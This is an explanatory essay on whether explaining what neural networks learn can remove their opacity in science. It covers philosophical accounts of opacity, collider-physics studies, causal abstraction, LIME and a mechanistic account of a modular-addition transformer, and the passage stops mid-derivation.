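# Can the Opacity of Neural Networks in Science Be Removed by Explaining What They Have Learned?

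## What is opaque about a network whose every weight can be read?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. A computer sets these numbers by correcting them slightly after each batch of examples. Scientists use such networks to predict the shapes of proteins and to find pulsars in radio surveys, often with better results than any earlier method. Anyone who has the trained network can read every number and repeat every multiplication, but usually nobody can explain, in terms a colleague could use, why these numbers give these answers. Philosophers of science call this opacity. They disagree about what exactly is missing, and the answer affects whether an explanation could ever supply it.

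At the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, detectors register some 600 million collision events a second, and automatic procedures discard all but about 100 of them. Creel reports in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that physicists on one of the collider's experiments were considering deep learning (the use of networks with many layers) for this job. Some physicists called the prospect "a nightmare" because nobody could reconstruct why such a network keeps one event and discards another.

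### A network small enough to follow by hand

A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and its own constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The result is the unit's activation. One common function is max(z, 0), where z is the sum, which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, which means only that the user neither sets their values nor reads them as the answer.

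Take two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1, and two hidden units:

h1 = max(x1 + x2, 0)

h2 = max(x1 + x2 − 1, 0)

output = h1 − 2·h2

The network has six weights (four ones leading into the hidden units, then 1 and −2 leading out) and two biases (0 and −1). Its whole behaviour can be written in four lines.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
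| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is on. The mechanism is also easy to explain. Unit h1 counts the inputs that are on. Unit h2 is 0 unless both are on, when it is 1. The output is h1 minus twice h2, so when both inputs are on it is 2 − 2 = 0.

The network needs its hidden layer because a single unit cannot do this job. Suppose a unit outputs yes whenever w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b is above zero. To output no when both inputs are off, it needs b ≤ 0. To output yes for each input alone, it needs w1 + b > 0 and w2 + b > 0. Adding these two gives w1 + w2 + 2b > 0, hence w1 + w2 + b > −b ≥ 0, so the unit wrongly outputs yes when both inputs are on. The university course chapter *Breaking Through* describes the hidden layer's contribution as a change of coordinates that makes it possible to separate the cases with a straight line, by plotting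 them by h1 and h2 instead of x1 and x2.

In practice, programmers find the weights by training the network rather than choosing them by hand. A programmer starts the network with random weights, runs it on examples with known answers and measures its error with a formula called the loss. Calculus gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss, and the program repeatedly moves every weight a small step in that direction. For example, suppose that all the numbers above are right except the last, which is −1.5 instead of −2. With both inputs on, the output is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 instead of 0, so the squared error is 0.25. The slope of that error with respect to the weight is 2 × 0.5 × h2 = 1. If the program lowers the weight by a tenth of the slope, the weight becomes −1.6 and the output 0.4. The next step gives −1.68 and 0.32, and so on towards −2 and 0. The other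 three input pairs have no effect on this weight, because h2 is zero for all of them.

A large network does the same arithmetic with more numbers. A modest one that physicists built in 2014 had 279,901 of them, and current language models have billions. Someone with the weights and an input could still follow the activations layer by layer and arrive at the right output. Creel argues that this person still would not know why the network classified the input correctly, or how much each unit contributed. ATH description such as "count the inputs and cancel a count of two" is easy to find for a network with eight numbers. Nobody has a similar description of the network with 279,901, and a printout of its weights does not provide one.

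### Definitions of opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys wrote the standard definition of opacity with computer simulations in mind. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant" elements, meaning those that matter for what the person is trying to know. So the same network can be opaque to one person and transparent to another, or opaque this year and transparent next year. A network can also be opaque to someone who knows every weight, if the relevant elements are something other than the weights.

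Paraphrases sometimes make the definition of opacity stricter. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) calls a process opaque when it is impossible for a scientist to know the relevant factors. If opacity is defined this way, no explanation could remove it. The milder wording leaves open whether an explanation could, and that question should stay open until someone has investigated it.

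Creel divides the missing knowledge into three levels. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm that a program carries out, the high-level rules by which it turns input into output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of one particular run, including the hardware and data used. Her examples show why scientists might want each. Climate modellers patch their programs with fixes that have no theoretical motive, and after enough patches nobody is sure what the algorithm is. Cosmologists compared two standard software packages and found coding errors, previously unnoticed in the field, in how the packages computed integrals. Cosmic rays flip bits in the memory of balloon-borne telescopes, and scientists cannot discover this by studying the algorithm or the code.

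In Creel's view, a person can have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others, and here she disagrees with Humphreys. He had suggested earlier that a computation would become transparent if it were slowed down until a human could examine each step. Creel replies that examining a long program this way could take longer than a human life, and that even a complete trace of one path from input to output would not explain the program as a whole. Machine learning involves two algorithms. Programmers write the learning algorithm and know it well, but they do not know the algorithm that the trained network ends up carrying out. Creel therefore counts deep networks as functionally opaque even where someone can trace every unit. Duede denies them structural transparency too, because nobody can see how the weights realise an algorithm that nobody has identified.

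Duede also reports a set of terms from the philosopher John Zerilli. A model is tractable if a computer can run it. It is intelligible if a person could, in principle, work out what the relations between its elements mean. It is fathomable if a person can see straight away how it gets from inputs to outputs. A linear regression on three variables is all of these. Give it a thousand variables and it stops being fathomable, although each coefficient still has a plain meaning. A deep network is tractable and, for Zerilli, nothing more. (Creel and Zerilli both borrow from the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished levels at which one can describe an information-processing system.)

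Zerilli ties intelligibility to linearity, and this looks like a mistake. The two-input network is non-linear, but anyone can understand it at a glance. The computer scientist Anders Søgaard makes the same objection using small decision trees, which are non-linear and about as readable as a model can be.

### How a network learns and what it learns

Creel and Zerilli distinguish levels of access to the model. In 2022 Florian Boge, a philosopher of science, distinguished two kinds of opacity that also involve the data. How-opacity is not knowing how a network changes its function in response to data. In the worked example above, one weight went from −1.5 towards −2 and the reason for each step was visible, but nobody can follow hundreds of thousands of weights moving at once over a long series of batches. What-opacity is not knowing what features of the data the network has learned to use.

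Boge regards how-opacity as more of what scientists already had with complicated simulations, and he doubts that it does much harm to their understanding of the world. He takes an example from the philosopher Emily Sullivan, Thomas Schelling's model of housing segregation. The model shows how mild preferences about neighbours can produce segregated districts, and one can learn this from it without knowing what programming language it runs in, or whether it runs on a checkerboard. Boge considers what-opacity new. Scientists who write a simulation start from a conception of the thing simulated and write it into the code. When they build a deep network, they start from labelled data and a general-purpose architecture, and the network comes to exploit features during training that nobody wrote down.

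His evidence that such features exist comes from particle physics. In *Searching for Exotic Particles in High-Energy Physics with Deep Learning*, Baldi, Sadowski and Whiteson (2014) simulated two kinds of collision and trained networks to tell them apart. In the signal events, a hypothetical heavy Higgs boson decayed in stages into two W bosons and two bottom quarks, while in the background events a pair of top quarks decayed into the same particles.

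Physicists of the time would have computed invariant masses first, rather than give a network only the raw measurements. If a particle decays into two others with energies E1 and E2 and momenta p1 and p2, its mass m is given by m² = (E1 + E2)² − |p1 + p2|², and a histogram of m over many events peaks at the parent particle's mass. Baldi and colleagues had 21 low-level measurements per event, mostly momenta and angles, and seven masses computed from them. They trained networks on the measurements, on the masses, and on both together, and scored each network by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random signal event above a random background event. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

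| Network | 21 measurements | 7 constructed masses | both |
|---|---|---|---|
| shallow (one hidden layer) | 0.733 | 0.777 | 0.816 |
| deep (five layers) | 0.880 | 0.800 | 0.885 |

The shallow network relied on the masses the physicists supplied, but these raised the deep network's score by only 0.005. Size does not explain the difference, since a shallow network with 10,000 hidden units and slightly more adjustable numbers than the deep one reached only 0.790 on the raw measurements. Baldi and colleagues concluded that deep networks were "automatically discovering the insight contained in the high-level features".

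The table doesn't quite support that conclusion. Equal scores with and without the masses show that the deep network did not need them as inputs, but it could have computed them internally or used some other combination that works as well. The team did train separate networks to output the seven masses from the measurements, and the deep ones had a little over half the error of a linear regression. So a network can compute the masses approximately, but whether the classifier did remains open. The 0.800 may be the more interesting number. A deep network given only the masses did much worse than one given the raw measurements, so the successful network was using something that the seven masses do not capture. Baldi and colleagues looked at which events it selected and found that it kept signal events in regions where background dominates, but they did not determine what distinguished those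 events. On a second task, with supersymmetric particles, deep networks gained far less over shallow ones.

In *What is the Machine Learning?*, Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek (2017) tried to answer the question that the earlier study had left open. They begin with the example of a small network trained to separate points inside a circle from points outside it. The network learns a round boundary but cannot identify it as a circle, so a human who has the concept must do that.

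Their method, called data planing after the carpenter's tool, removes one quantity at a time from the training data. To remove the invariant mass m, for example, they give each event a weight inversely proportional to the density of events in its class at its value of m, with the same constant for signal and background. Every mass is then equally common in both classes, so mass no longer helps to tell them apart. They then train a new network on the reweighted data and measure how far its score falls. If the score drops to 0.5, no useful information is left.

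The test case was a hypothetical heavy particle, the Z′ boson, decaying into an electron and a positron against a background of pairs from ordinary photons. When the Z′ couples equally to left- and right-handed particles, theory implies that only the mass separates signal from background. A deep network that received only the energies and momenta scored 0.989. After planing in the mass, a new deep network scored 0.494, no better than chance. When the Z′ couples only to left-handed particles, the directions of the electron and positron also differ slightly between signal and background. Even a network without hidden layers then scored 0.627 after planing in the mass. Its output correlated at 0.90 with the rapidity difference, which compares how strongly the two particles travel along the beam. After planing in both the mass and the rapidity difference, the deep network's score fell to 0.532.

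The method is clever, but as Chang and colleagues acknowledge, it does not invert the network to find the function it computes. They train a new network on each planed data set, and the falling scores measure what the data contain. In the symmetric case, the results are strong evidence that the original network used the mass or an equivalent of it, because it could not have scored 0.989 otherwise. This inference concerns the information the network used and does not reveal its internal steps. The physicists also had to think of the mass and the rapidity difference before they could plane them away.

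Collider physicists have since used the technique for other purposes. *Mass Agnostic Jet Taggers* (2019) applies the same weighting to keep a classifier of particle jets from relying on the jet's mass. In *Deep-Learned Event Variables for Collider Phenomenology* (2021), networks that compress each event to a low-dimensional summary reproduced the invariant mass and two related quantities on simple types of event. Again, physicists already knew these quantities.

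Boge uses the planing study to argue that how-opacity and what-opacity are independent. He counts two aspects of a process's opacity as independent if one can address them with disjoint sets of variables that refer to distinct features of the process. He compares the planing study with an experiment by Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby, who tracked how much information each hidden layer carried about the input and the desired output during training. They saw the layers first gain information about the output and then lose information about the input. (Later work found that this result depends on the choice of non-linear function.) Their data were dots on a sphere, standing in for a whole class of tasks, and their analysis did not involve what the dots meant. The planing study instead used physical quantities and overall scores as its variables, and did not consider the course of training.

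The separation is slightly less clean than Boge presents it. Chang and colleagues compared networks with no hidden layers to networks with three to test whether the remaining information was linear, so they did use the architecture as a variable. But identifying mass in the symmetric case requires only the deep networks' scores, so Boge's criterion holds for that result.

### A rival division

Søgaard draws a different distinction, between training-opacity and inference-opacity. A network is training-opaque if experts cannot, on inspection, say how its training data produced its weights. It is inference-opaque if they cannot, on inspection, say why in general it gives a certain output for a certain input. Inference-opacity does not depend on how the network acquired its weights. A network that reached the eight numbers in the two-input example by luck, without training, would be exactly as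 readable as one that reached them by gradient steps.

To find what causes opacity, Søgaard takes a model that everyone finds transparent, such as a small decision tree, adds one suspect property and checks whether the model becomes opaque. Continuous values, non-linearity and internal variables without an assigned meaning do not make it opaque, but a million nested if-then rules do. He concludes that size is enough to cause inference-opacity. He also suggests that no small model is inference-opaque, though he admits he has no proof that size is the only cause. Training-opacity comes from training in batches whose order affects the result, and even a network with two weights can have it. Boge holds that what-opacity is unique to deep learning, but if Søgaard is right about size, other large models have much the same problem, and the natural remedy is a shorter description that is faithful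 to the original model.

The "why" in Søgaard's definition of inference-opacity can take two kinds of answer. One answer to why the network in the planing study classifies a certain event as a Z′ is that the electron and positron have a combined mass near that of the Z′, and the study supports this answer. Another would describe the steps by which the network gets from eight energies and momenta to its score, but nobody in the study had such a description.

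Gim's *Explaining What Machine Learning Learns through Explainable AI* (2026) uses Boge's distinction to criticize explainable AI, the field that builds tools for explaining what machine-learning models do. Gim argues that many of its methods mainly address how visible the computation is and leave the structure of what the network has learned largely unresolved, so much of Boge's what-opacity remains. Gim concludes that trust based on explanation needs access to the learned structures that produce the outputs, and that a record of good predictions cannot replace this access. On this view, the missing "what" is a representation inside the network, meaning a pattern of activations that carries information and that the network uses as information. Boge is wary of this idea and regards talk of a model inside the network as a metaphor until scientists construct that model themselves.

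### Explaining the network and explaining the world

Suppose that x1 and x2 are switches at the top and bottom of a staircase, and that a lamp between them is on when exactly one switch is up. The two-input network predicts without error whether the lamp is on by counting the raised switches and cancelling its output when the count is two. In the circuit itself, two wires run between the switches, and each switch touches one of them. Current flows when both switches touch the same wire, which with this wiring happens when one is up and the other is down. Nothing in this circuit counts switches, so a person could understand the network completely and still know nothing about the wires.

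A scientific model's target system is the part of the world the model is about. The staircase shows why explaining a network differs from explaining its target. The same eight numbers would work if x1 and x2 were two propositions of which exactly one is true. As Boge points out, a trained network's interpretation comes from what its users take the inputs and outputs to be. Duede calls networks unintelligible because their mathematics generally has no intelligible interpretation in terms of the target system. The staircase network does have one, since h1 stands for the number of raised switches, but this interpretation doesn't explain the wiring.

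Boge describes three steps for getting from a network to the world. Scientists give the inputs and outputs a meaning before training, establish what the trained network represents given that meaning, and then use background knowledge to connect what it represents to a mechanism. Sullivan calls a lack of evidence for this last connection link uncertainty. In the case of the Z′, the last step took almost no work. Physicists already had a theory on which a heavy particle produces a peak in the mass distribution at its own mass, while the photon background falls off smoothly, so when they found that the data separate by mass, they could already explain why. Boge worries about networks that pick out something no existing theory explains. From a complete account of such a network, physicists would learn which combination of measurements to look at, but they would still have to find out why that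 combination is informative.

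## What would count as a non-trivial explanation?

The full record of a network's arithmetic on a given input is, in one sense, a complete account of what the network does with that input, and anyone with the weights already has it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this record the "straightforward explanation" and note that it is a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input. (Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the internal steps of trained networks.) Every network has such an explanation, but it is rarely useful to anyone.

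Proving that the two-input network outputs 0 on (1, 1) takes three lines: h1 = 1 + 1 = 2, then h2 = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, then 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. For the physicists' 2014 network, a proof of this kind takes roughly 280,000 multiplications for a single collision, and each new collision requires another proof. Some researchers therefore judge an explanation by how much it shortens such proofs.

A table of inputs and outputs has a different defect, because a reader can know it by heart and still not be able to tell how the network gets its answers. This is true even of the table for the two-input network, which has four rows and no errors. Length is also a problem for larger networks, since a full table for the Higgs study would need 2,097,152 rows even if each of the 21 measurements could take only two values. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that an account of behaviour alone is a poor guide to unfamiliar cases,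 because it has to leave out parts of a large input space or lump many inputs together. They compare such accounts to zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic procedures that convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything about why.

Shortness alone is not enough either. A zip file of the weights is shorter than the weights, and a computer can rebuild them from it exactly, but the zip file is even harder to read. There is still a good argument for linking understanding with compression, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi take from the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld. On his account, someone understands a series of observations if they have a more concise account from which they could reproduce the data or predict more. For example, a formula and a starting position can replace a long table of a pendulum's positions. The zip file shows that compression is not sufficient for understanding,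 so Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanations as compressions that help people understand. That last condition excludes the zip file, but it is also the hardest part of the definition to check.

### Four questions about an opaque system

Part of the difficulty is that "why does the network do this?" can mean several things. Creel and Zerilli borrowed from the vision scientist David Marr, who described information-processing systems at three levels. The computational level concerns what a system computes and why that computation is appropriate. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps it uses, and the implementational level concerns the physical parts that carry them out.

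In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) turns these levels into four questions about opaque computing systems. Here are the answers for the two-input network when it predicts the staircase lamp.

| Level | Question | Answer for the staircase network |
|---|---|---|
| computational | what does it do? | it outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1 |
| computational | why does it do that? | the lamp is on when exactly one switch is up, and the output tracks this |
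| algorithmic | how does it do it? | it counts the raised switches and subtracts two when both are up |
| implementational | where does this happen? | in certain circuits of the computer's chip |

Zednik starts from Humphreys' definition of opacity and concludes that different people need different answers. His example is a network that scores loan applications. The bank teller needs to know what to type in and what comes out. The applicant and the regulator need to know which facts about the applicant the score depends on, which is a why-question. The people who need to know how the system works are mostly the engineers, because they have to change it.

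Answering one of the first two questions may not answer the other. In a well-known and probably apocryphal story, a network was trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy tanks in photographs. The photographers had taken the friendly tanks in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud, and the network classified the photographs correctly by recognising the weather. As Zednik points out, answering a why-question means examining the environment in which the system learned or works, and many users never need to look inside the system.

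How-questions do require looking inside, because two methods can give the same answers. Zednik describes an experiment in which Dieuwke Hupkes and colleagues studied networks that read expressions such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7) from left to right. One strategy evaluates each bracket when it closes: 2 − 3 = −1, then −1 + 7 = 6, then 5 − 6 = −1. Another removes the brackets and flips signs along the way: 5 − 2 = 3, then 3 + 3 = 6, then 6 − 7 = −1. The answers agree, but just after reading the 3, the first strategy holds the value −1 and the second holds 6. The team used secondary networks, called diagnostic classifiers, to read these intermediate values from the hidden activations. Their results fitted the second strategy better.

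A network's weights determine every step of its computation, but Zednik thinks they are seldom a useful answer to a how-question, because nobody can tell in advance whether changing one weight will alter the behaviour completely or imperceptibly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi assign the weights and their multiplications to Marr's implementational level, whereas Zednik reserves that level for hardware. His classification seems better, since the same weights run on any chip, but the choice matters little here because on both views the missing explanation is at a higher level than the weights.

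### Testing an explanation of the two-input network

The staircase network's algorithm can serve as a small model in its own right, with two internal variables:

C = x1 + x2 (the count)

B = 1 if both inputs are 1, otherwise 0 (the mark)

output = C − 2B

The explanation is that C corresponds to unit h1 and B to unit h2. We can test this by changing a value inside the network and checking whether the output changes as predicted. On input (1, 1), h2 is 1. We then run the network on (1, 0), where h2 would normally be 0, and set it to 1. The count C is still 1, but B, the mark for two, is now present, so the explanation predicts an output of 1 − 2 = −1. The network computes 1 − 2 × 1 = −1, which matches the prediction.

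None of the four ordinary inputs produces −1, so nobody could have read this prediction off the table. It is not very surprising, though, because in such a small network the explanation almost repeats the formulas. The test is more valuable for ruling out rival accounts. Two such accounts also get all four inputs right. In the first, the network counts the inputs and then derives the mark by checking whether the count is two. In the second, h1 registers that at least one input is on, h2 registers that both are, and the output is h1 minus h2.

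| Run | Network | Count and mark, each from the inputs | Mark derived from the count | "At least one" minus "both" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| four ordinary inputs | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| (1, 0) with h2 set to 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) with h1 set to 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The first rival fails in the last row. If the network derived the mark from the count, raising the count to two would switch the mark on and bring the output to 0, but h2 takes its value directly from the inputs, so it stays the same. The second rival fails in the row above. All three accounts sound reasonable, and someone who only ran the network on ordinary inputs would have no grounds for choosing between them.

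### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines in general terms what the first account gets right. It treats both the network and the explanation as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule that determines each variable's value from the others. A simple intervention replaces a variable's rule with a constant, and an interchange intervention, like the one above, takes that constant from a run on a different input.

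The definition needs two maps. One, written τ, translates states of the network into states of the explanation. The other, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the explanation. The explanation is an exact transformation of the network if, for every intervention i that ω translates,

τ(state of the network after i) = state of the explanation after ω(i).

We can thus intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the intervention first and then run the explanation, and get the same values either way. In the example, i sets h2 to 1 on input (1, 0). Running the network with this intervention gives h1 = 1, h2 = 1 and an output of −1, which translate into a count of 1, a mark of 1 and an output of −1. Setting the mark to 1 in the explanation and running it gives the same three values.

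So far the explanation has as many internal variables as the network has hidden units, so it simplifies very little. Suppose training had instead produced five copies of h1, each with an outgoing weight of 1/5, and five copies of h2, each with −2/5. This network would have ten hidden units and forty adjustable numbers, but it would compute the same function. The same explanation would still apply, with C now corresponding to the group of five h1 copies and B to the group of five h2 copies. Geiger and colleagues call an explanation a constructive abstraction when each of its variables corresponds to a separate group of the network's variables and a leftover group holds whatever the explanation ignores. If someone changes only one copy in a group, the explanation has no corresponding intervention and makes no prediction.

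An explanation can also merge several values into one. Geiger and colleagues use the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. Explaining a peck by saying that the target was crimson would be misleading, since the bird would have pecked at scarlet too. "Red" is less detailed but gives the better explanation, because whether the target is red determines whether the bird pecks.

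In real networks, the relevant variables often do not correspond to separate groups of units. In one of the paper's examples, a network's two hidden values are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each unit carries a mixture of both. Rotating the coordinates back recovers the inputs. Geiger and colleagues extended the theory to variables that are combinations of activations and share units with other variables.

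The same move rescues one of the rejected rivals. Let "at least one" correspond to h1 − h2, rather than to h1 alone, and let "both" correspond to h2. On the four inputs, h1 − h2 is 0, 1, 1 and 1, as it should be. To switch "both" on during a run on (1, 0) while leaving "at least one" alone, one must now set h1 to 2 and h2 to 1. The network then outputs 2 − 2 = 0, and the account predicts 1 − 1 = 0. So "at least one minus both" is wrong as a claim about single units and right as a claim about these combinations. Someone who offers the verbal account without the map has not yet offered anything testable. (The count-and-mark account remains correct under its own map, which raises the further question of whether a network has only one explanation.)

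Exact agreement is too strict a requirement for large networks. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), mechanistic work on large language models in effect aims at approximate causal abstraction, which allows some mismatch. Suppose training had stopped with the last weight at −1.9. The intervention would then give −0.9 where the explanation predicts −1, and most people would still accept the explanation. Geiger and colleagues measure agreement by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the explanation correctly predicts the network's output.

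Such a score depends heavily on which swaps it includes. For example, we can test the second rival in its original form, matched to single units, by swapping h2 between all 16 ordered pairs of the four inputs, including each input with itself. The account predicts 10 of the 16 outputs correctly, or 62.5%, but in all ten the swap leaves h2 unchanged. It is wrong in all six cases where h2 changes.

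### Matching the network's own steps

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network which generalises, meaning that it does well on data it has not seen, must have learned some structure from its training data. They call the idealised account of the network's behaviour in terms of this structure its ur-explanation, after the German prefix for something original, and a good explanation matches it. The ur-explanation describes computations over learned representations, and it exists whether or not anyone has found it.

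An explanation is then behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation. Under their formal definition, the intermediate values that the explanation supplies for each layer must closely match the network's activations there, over some range of inputs. They want explanations detailed enough to run, like a sketch of a program that a programmer could complete.

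This definition is too weak. The first rival above, which derives the mark from the count, satisfies it by giving the right values for h1 and h2 on all four inputs. But the intervention on h1 showed that this rival has the steps wrong. Elsewhere in the paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi require the causal structure of the explanation to be faithful to that of the network at each stage. The rival fails this stronger condition, which is the one to keep. Causal abstraction provides a way to test it.

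They also require explanations to give a continuous chain of causes and refer to real entities. For example, saying that a metal rod expands when heated because all metals do cites a law, while saying that its atoms vibrate more and their average spacing grows gives a mechanism. Similarly, "well-trained networks usually get this task right" is true of the staircase network but doesn't explain its steps.

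An ur-explanation need not be interesting. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that some networks have memorised answers or rely on a bag of faulty heuristics. If a network has memorised random labels, the most faithful account of it may be almost as long as the table of labels, and that would not be the interpreter's fault.

An explanation in terms of computations over representations requires the network to have representations, and a pattern of activations does not become one because a researcher can label it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions for representation from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. First, the activations must carry enough information about a property that someone can train a probe (a simple classifier) to read the property from them. Second, the network must use this information, so that removing it makes the network worse at its task. Third, the activations must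 be able to misrepresent the input, so that inserting activations from elsewhere can predictably make the network respond as if the input had a property that it lacks.

h2 meets all three conditions for representing the fact that both switches are up. It carries the information, since it is 1 in exactly that case. The network uses this information, since setting h2 to 0 on input (1, 1) changes the output from 0 to 2. For the third condition, suppose that the users read any output above one half as "lamp on". Inserting h2 = 1 into the run on (1, 0) lowers the output to −1, which they read as "off", the answer for two raised switches.

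Now add a third hidden unit, h3 = max(x1, 0), with an outgoing weight of zero. A probe can read the state of the first switch from h3 without error, but changing h3 does not affect the output, so h3 satisfies the first condition and fails the second. Probes alone cannot show whether a unit affects the output. Zednik makes the related complaint that diagnostic classifiers offer no obvious way to change what the network does. He contrasts them with an experiment on image-generating networks by David Bau and colleagues, who found units that responded to trees and removed trees from the generated pictures by switching those units off.

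Neither of the two collider studies met this standard. Baldi and colleagues did not look for the invariant masses in the activations of the network that classified the events, or change those activations to see whether the network's output depended on them. The planing study did not identify which activations represent the mass.

### Are simplified explanations only rationalisations?

Much of explainable AI does not look for internal steps. One widely used method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), explains a single output. It makes many slightly altered copies of the input, runs the network on them, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients show which parts of the input mattered. In one well-known case, LIME showed that a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies was relying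 on snow in the background.

Applied in this spirit to the staircase network at (1, 0), with the most distant input ignored, the best linear formula is

output = x1 − x2.

Subtracting the second switch's value from the first's gives the right answers for (1, 0) and for the two inputs that differ from it by one switch, but for (0, 1) it gives −1 instead of 1. A user learns from this formula that the lamp is on at (1, 0) because the first switch is up and the second is down, and that moving either would turn it off. This is true and useful, but the network does not subtract one switch from the other.

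Critics such as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin object to explanations of this kind because they compute a different function from the network and sometimes disagree with its outputs. The critics conclude that such explanations are rationalisations, plausible stories that may have no connection with how the network reached its answer. In their view, these explanations are worse than useless, because people who accept them wrongly believe they understand the network. Geiger and colleagues similarly warn interpretability researchers against "just-so" stories unconnected to a network's internal workings.

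A philosophical defence of LIME accepts both facts but rejects the conclusion. Scientific models also work differently from the things they describe, and they too make errors. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure and volume of a gas to its amount and temperature as if its molecules took up no space and never attracted one another. No such molecules exist, and the van der Waals equation, which corrects for both assumptions, is more accurate. Yet the ideal gas law helps students understand something about gases. Similarly, to explain why vampire bats feed unsuccessful hunters, biologists model the bats as players in a repeated game, in an infinite population that reproduces asexually. These assumptions are far from true, but they isolate the effect of returned favours from other influences on the bats' behaviour.

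Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods idealisations, and the defence identifies three ways they help. They make a model simple enough to grasp. They set some influences to zero, which signals that these make no important difference. And they suppress some real influences so that a pattern of interest stands out. LIME's formulas do all three, because they are linear, give unimportant parts of the input a coefficient of zero, and describe only small changes around one case. The argument is that false assumptions cannot by themselves prevent LIME from giving understanding, since they do not prevent the gas law from doing so. The defence admits, however, that explanation methods often disagree about which features mattered, and that an adversary can fool some of them.

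The defence shows that a simplified explanation can help someone understand, but it is weaker when the question is how a network works. The formula x1 − x2 describes how the output depends on the inputs near one case, so Zednik lists LIME among the tools for what- and why-questions. The formula has no variables for h1 and h2, so it cannot be used to predict what happens when one changes them. Physicists also know when the gas law breaks down, because they have compared it with measurements and better equations, whereas a user of LIME does not always know how far from the original input the formula holds.

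Faithful explanations idealise as well. The count-and-mark account of a network whose last weight is −1.9 is strictly false, and so is an account of a large network that ignores thousands of units with small effects. But unlike a rationalisation, each account makes a claim about the network's internal steps, and we can intervene on those steps to find out how large its errors are and where they occur. A standard for explanations should therefore allow simplification but require that the resulting errors be measured.

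### Four tests

The tests below apply to explanations of a network, not of its target system. They can conflict, since leaving out detail makes an explanation shorter but usually less exact. How much error is tolerable depends on the purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that someone who wants guarantees about a critical system needs more precision than someone who only wants to monitor or steer it.

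- The explanation is shorter than what it explains. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that its length should grow more slowly than the number of parameters, and should not depend on the number of input examples. A trace of the arithmetic and a full table both fail.

- It is faithful under intervention. When someone changes an activation that corresponds to one of its variables, the network's output changes as the explanation predicts. The interventions have to include ones that really alter the variable, or the test is too easy.

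- It is predictive on new inputs. Someone who had seen only the first three rows of the two-input table might propose that the network outputs 1 when at least one input is on. The fourth row refutes this. The explanation must be fixed before the new inputs are run, so that nobody can adjust it to fit.

- It is intelligible to the people who are meant to use it. Like opacity, this is relative to a person: "the network uses the invariant mass" explains something to a particle physicist and very little to most other people. One practical sign is that users can work out the effect of an intervention from the explanation, without running the network. Whether people could come to understand everything important that networks learn is a separate conjecture, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism.

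## What does a complete explanation of a small network look like?

The networks that researchers understand best do arithmetic that people could already do. One of them adds two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, which means that 113 is subtracted from any sum of 113 or more. For example, 50 + 80 gives 130 − 113 = 17. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network on this task and then worked out its internal steps.

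The network is a transformer, the type used in current language models. A transformer turns each input symbol into a vector, the symbol's embedding. An attention layer then passes information between positions by adding up their vectors in proportions that the network computes from the input. After an ordinary hidden layer with 512 units, the network gives every possible answer a score, or logit, and predicts the answer with the highest score. Going by its dimensions, this network has roughly 227,000 adjustable numbers, nearly as many as the physicists' network of 2014. It receives the input numbers as arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the input indicates that 51 comes after 50.

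### Addition as rotation

According to Nanda and colleagues, the network places the numbers on a circle and adds them by adding their angles. The number n sits at the angle w·n, where w = 2πk/113 and the frequency k is a whole number. At k = 14, consecutive numbers are about 44.6 degrees apart. With whole turns subtracted, a = 50 sits at 70.1 degrees and b = 80 at 328.1 degrees. The embeddings contain the cosine and sine of each angle, which are 0.34 and 0.94 for a, and 0.85 and −0.53 for b.

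The attention layer and the hidden layer combine them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb) = 0.34 × 0.85 + 0.94 × 0.53 = 0.79

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb) = 0.94 × 0.85 − 0.34 × 0.53 = 0.62

These are the cosine and sine of 38.2 degrees, the angle for 17. The network doesn't need to subtract 113 separately, because 113 steps make exactly 14 full turns.

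The network then scores each candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which it gets from the two results above:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

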